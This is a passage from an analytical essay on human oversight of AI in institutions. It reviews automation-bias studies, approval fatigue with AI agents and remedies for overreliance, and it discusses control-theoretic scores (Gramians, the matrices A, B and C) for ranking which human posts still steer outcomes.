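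Agreement alone is a poor measure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. Participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. If they would otherwise have split evenly between two options, 55 percent agreement implies a w of only 0.1. This may explain why EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's policy research group, described the same participants as largely ignoring the AI.

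Training does not reliably protect people from errors in AI suggestions. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT and that the group with the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

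Other studies found weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked people to make an identification before seeing an AI's recommendation, then counted how often they switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 9.0 percent among the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at the US Military Academy. The study didn't test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to flag. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. (The review's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so its exact counts are uncertain.)

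The most reassuring result comes from a trial with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who had not. The classifier did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though copying would also be hard to detect if the chatbot's assessments resembled what the doctors would have written anyway.

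These experiments mostly concern single pieces of advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it is harder to oversee AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Users have to approve actions faster than anyone can review them and stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Careless approvals can also affect later systems if developers train them on those approvals. This is a position paper that draws on other studies and does not test its proposals, which include deliberate pauses, rotating overseers and practice without AI.

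Evidence supports some remedies. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, although they preferred designs without this requirement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases the system is known to get wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers when managers measure throughput. It also mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back towards their old habits, so w can fall over time as well as rise.

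An institution can measure w by planting errors and then scale each post's column by 1 − w, and the placement theorems apply as before. They stop applying if w depends on which other posts are filled. For example, if one reviewer handles 200 cases a day, appointing a second halves the load and makes the first more careful, so returns increase again. Job descriptions are a poor substitute for a test because organisations only partly follow their own rules. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, explains that working habits develop through informal communication and negotiation, and that managers can't fully determine them.

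### Estimating A and relying on a straight line

Economists have estimated linear dynamics for whole economies, and central banks have long used such models. The network data behind the driver-node counts for companies are much less detailed, since those counts depend only on which links exist, while computing a Gramian also requires the strengths of the links.

An institution that tracks 20 quantities has 400 entries in A. Five years of monthly records give about 60 observations for estimating the 20 coefficients in each row, and many quantities will have moved together. The columns of B_H are even harder to estimate, because the records must include occasions when the person in a post changed something for reasons unrelated to the rest of the system. The shares computed in earlier work were most sensitive to errors when changes faded slowly, as they often do in institutions.

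Linearisation supports claims about small changes. If a smooth system's linear model is controllable at an equilibrium, inputs can steer the real system to every state close enough to that equilibrium. But an approval rate of 90 percent can't rise by 20 points, even if the energy formula gives a finite energy for that change. Thresholds can also make the linear model miss changes that are possible. Suppose an agency ignores the first three successful appeals on an issue and changes its practice by one unit for each further one. The linear model at zero appeals has no link from appeals to practice, so the appeals post scores zero for this outcome, even though five successful appeals would change practice by two units.

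Inputs that change links raise the same difficulty. Zhao and Cortés prove that x'W⁻¹x is a lower bound on the energy needed to reach x, but only if the inputs stay below a certain size. In a five-node example, their theorem caps the input size at 0.0011. Without this cap, large inputs can make the energy per unit of movement arbitrarily small.

Cremonini and Casamassima (2018), in *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information*, question whether controllability is the right approach for social networks. They argue that full controllability is not necessary, because people usually want to avoid a bad course of events rather than reach one exact state. They also argue that it is not sufficient, because the best nodes may be unavailable or too expensive, and people may resist if they notice they are being steered. In their simulations, conversations also create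 and strengthen the network's links. They test an alternative, exposing selected people to random new topics, and find strong effects, but only in artificial networks.

Some conclusions hold even when the estimates are poor. If no path leads from any human-held post to an outcome, people in those posts can't steer it, however strong or weak the links are. An analyst can check this from a diagram. For finer comparisons, the analyst can score the posts under many plausible versions of A and rely only on differences that appear in nearly all of them.

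### Whose outcomes count

The matrix C specifies the outcomes, and theorems about Gramians don't determine what C should be. Suppose one post moves benefit payments by 3 units and administrative costs by 1, while another moves payments by 1 and costs by 2. If both outcomes have equal weight, the weighted traces are 10 and 5, so the first post ranks higher. If costs count twice as much, their row in C doubles, the traces become 13 and 17, and the second post ranks higher. With the log determinant, such weights don't affect the ranking, so the political choice is which outcomes to include.

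Liu and Xu hold that people should choose an AI system's goals collectively instead of leaving the choice to programmers alone. The same applies to C. An institution could rank posts separately by the outcomes that claimants, staff and taxpayers each care about, and look for posts that do well in every ranking. More computation won't resolve conflicts between the rankings.

The Gramian also measures power regardless of how it is used. Reaching x takes the same energy as reaching −x, so people in a post that lets them raise payments with little effort can cut them just as easily. This matters because independent judgement can be bad. According to EU Policy Lab, the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment ignored the AI in ways that matched their own prejudices, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable than others. A fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate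 it. More steering capacity would have given those professionals' prejudices more effect.

The energy formula also treats everybody in H as one controller with one plan. Two people who push equally hard in opposite directions move nothing, although their combined Gramian is larger than either's alone. A legislature and a court may be valuable because they can oppose each other, but W_H would be the same if one faction controlled both.

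### A rough ranking, or none

Supporters of the method can point out that every decision about which posts to automate relies on a belief about influence. Writing that belief down as A, B and C lets other people dispute it. With a crude model, people can find that two posts duplicate each other or that humans no longer influence an outcome, which they can't learn from counting posts. These findings require only a plausible diagram and a comparison of a few dozen sets, not the 63 percent guarantee, exact link strengths or a long forecast.

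One argument against using the score is that a manager who wants to automate a post can cite its low score, and staff without mathematical training may find the score hard to challenge. The posts most at risk would be those whose value the Gramian omits, including posts that hold vetoes, owe duties to individual claimants or keep rival groups in check. The score could also lose its meaning once people rely on it. If an institution rewards departments for steering capacity, they can raise their scores by assuming larger effects for their own posts. And if automated systems respond strongly to human decisions, even the ranking may be wrong, as it was after each re-estimation in the example with two posts.

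The objections are strongest against removing a person because of a low score. They are weaker against using the model to look for gaps, because an institution would respond to a suspected gap by testing it. It can ask the people in the remaining posts to try to change an outcome on a small scale, and record whether the outcome changes.
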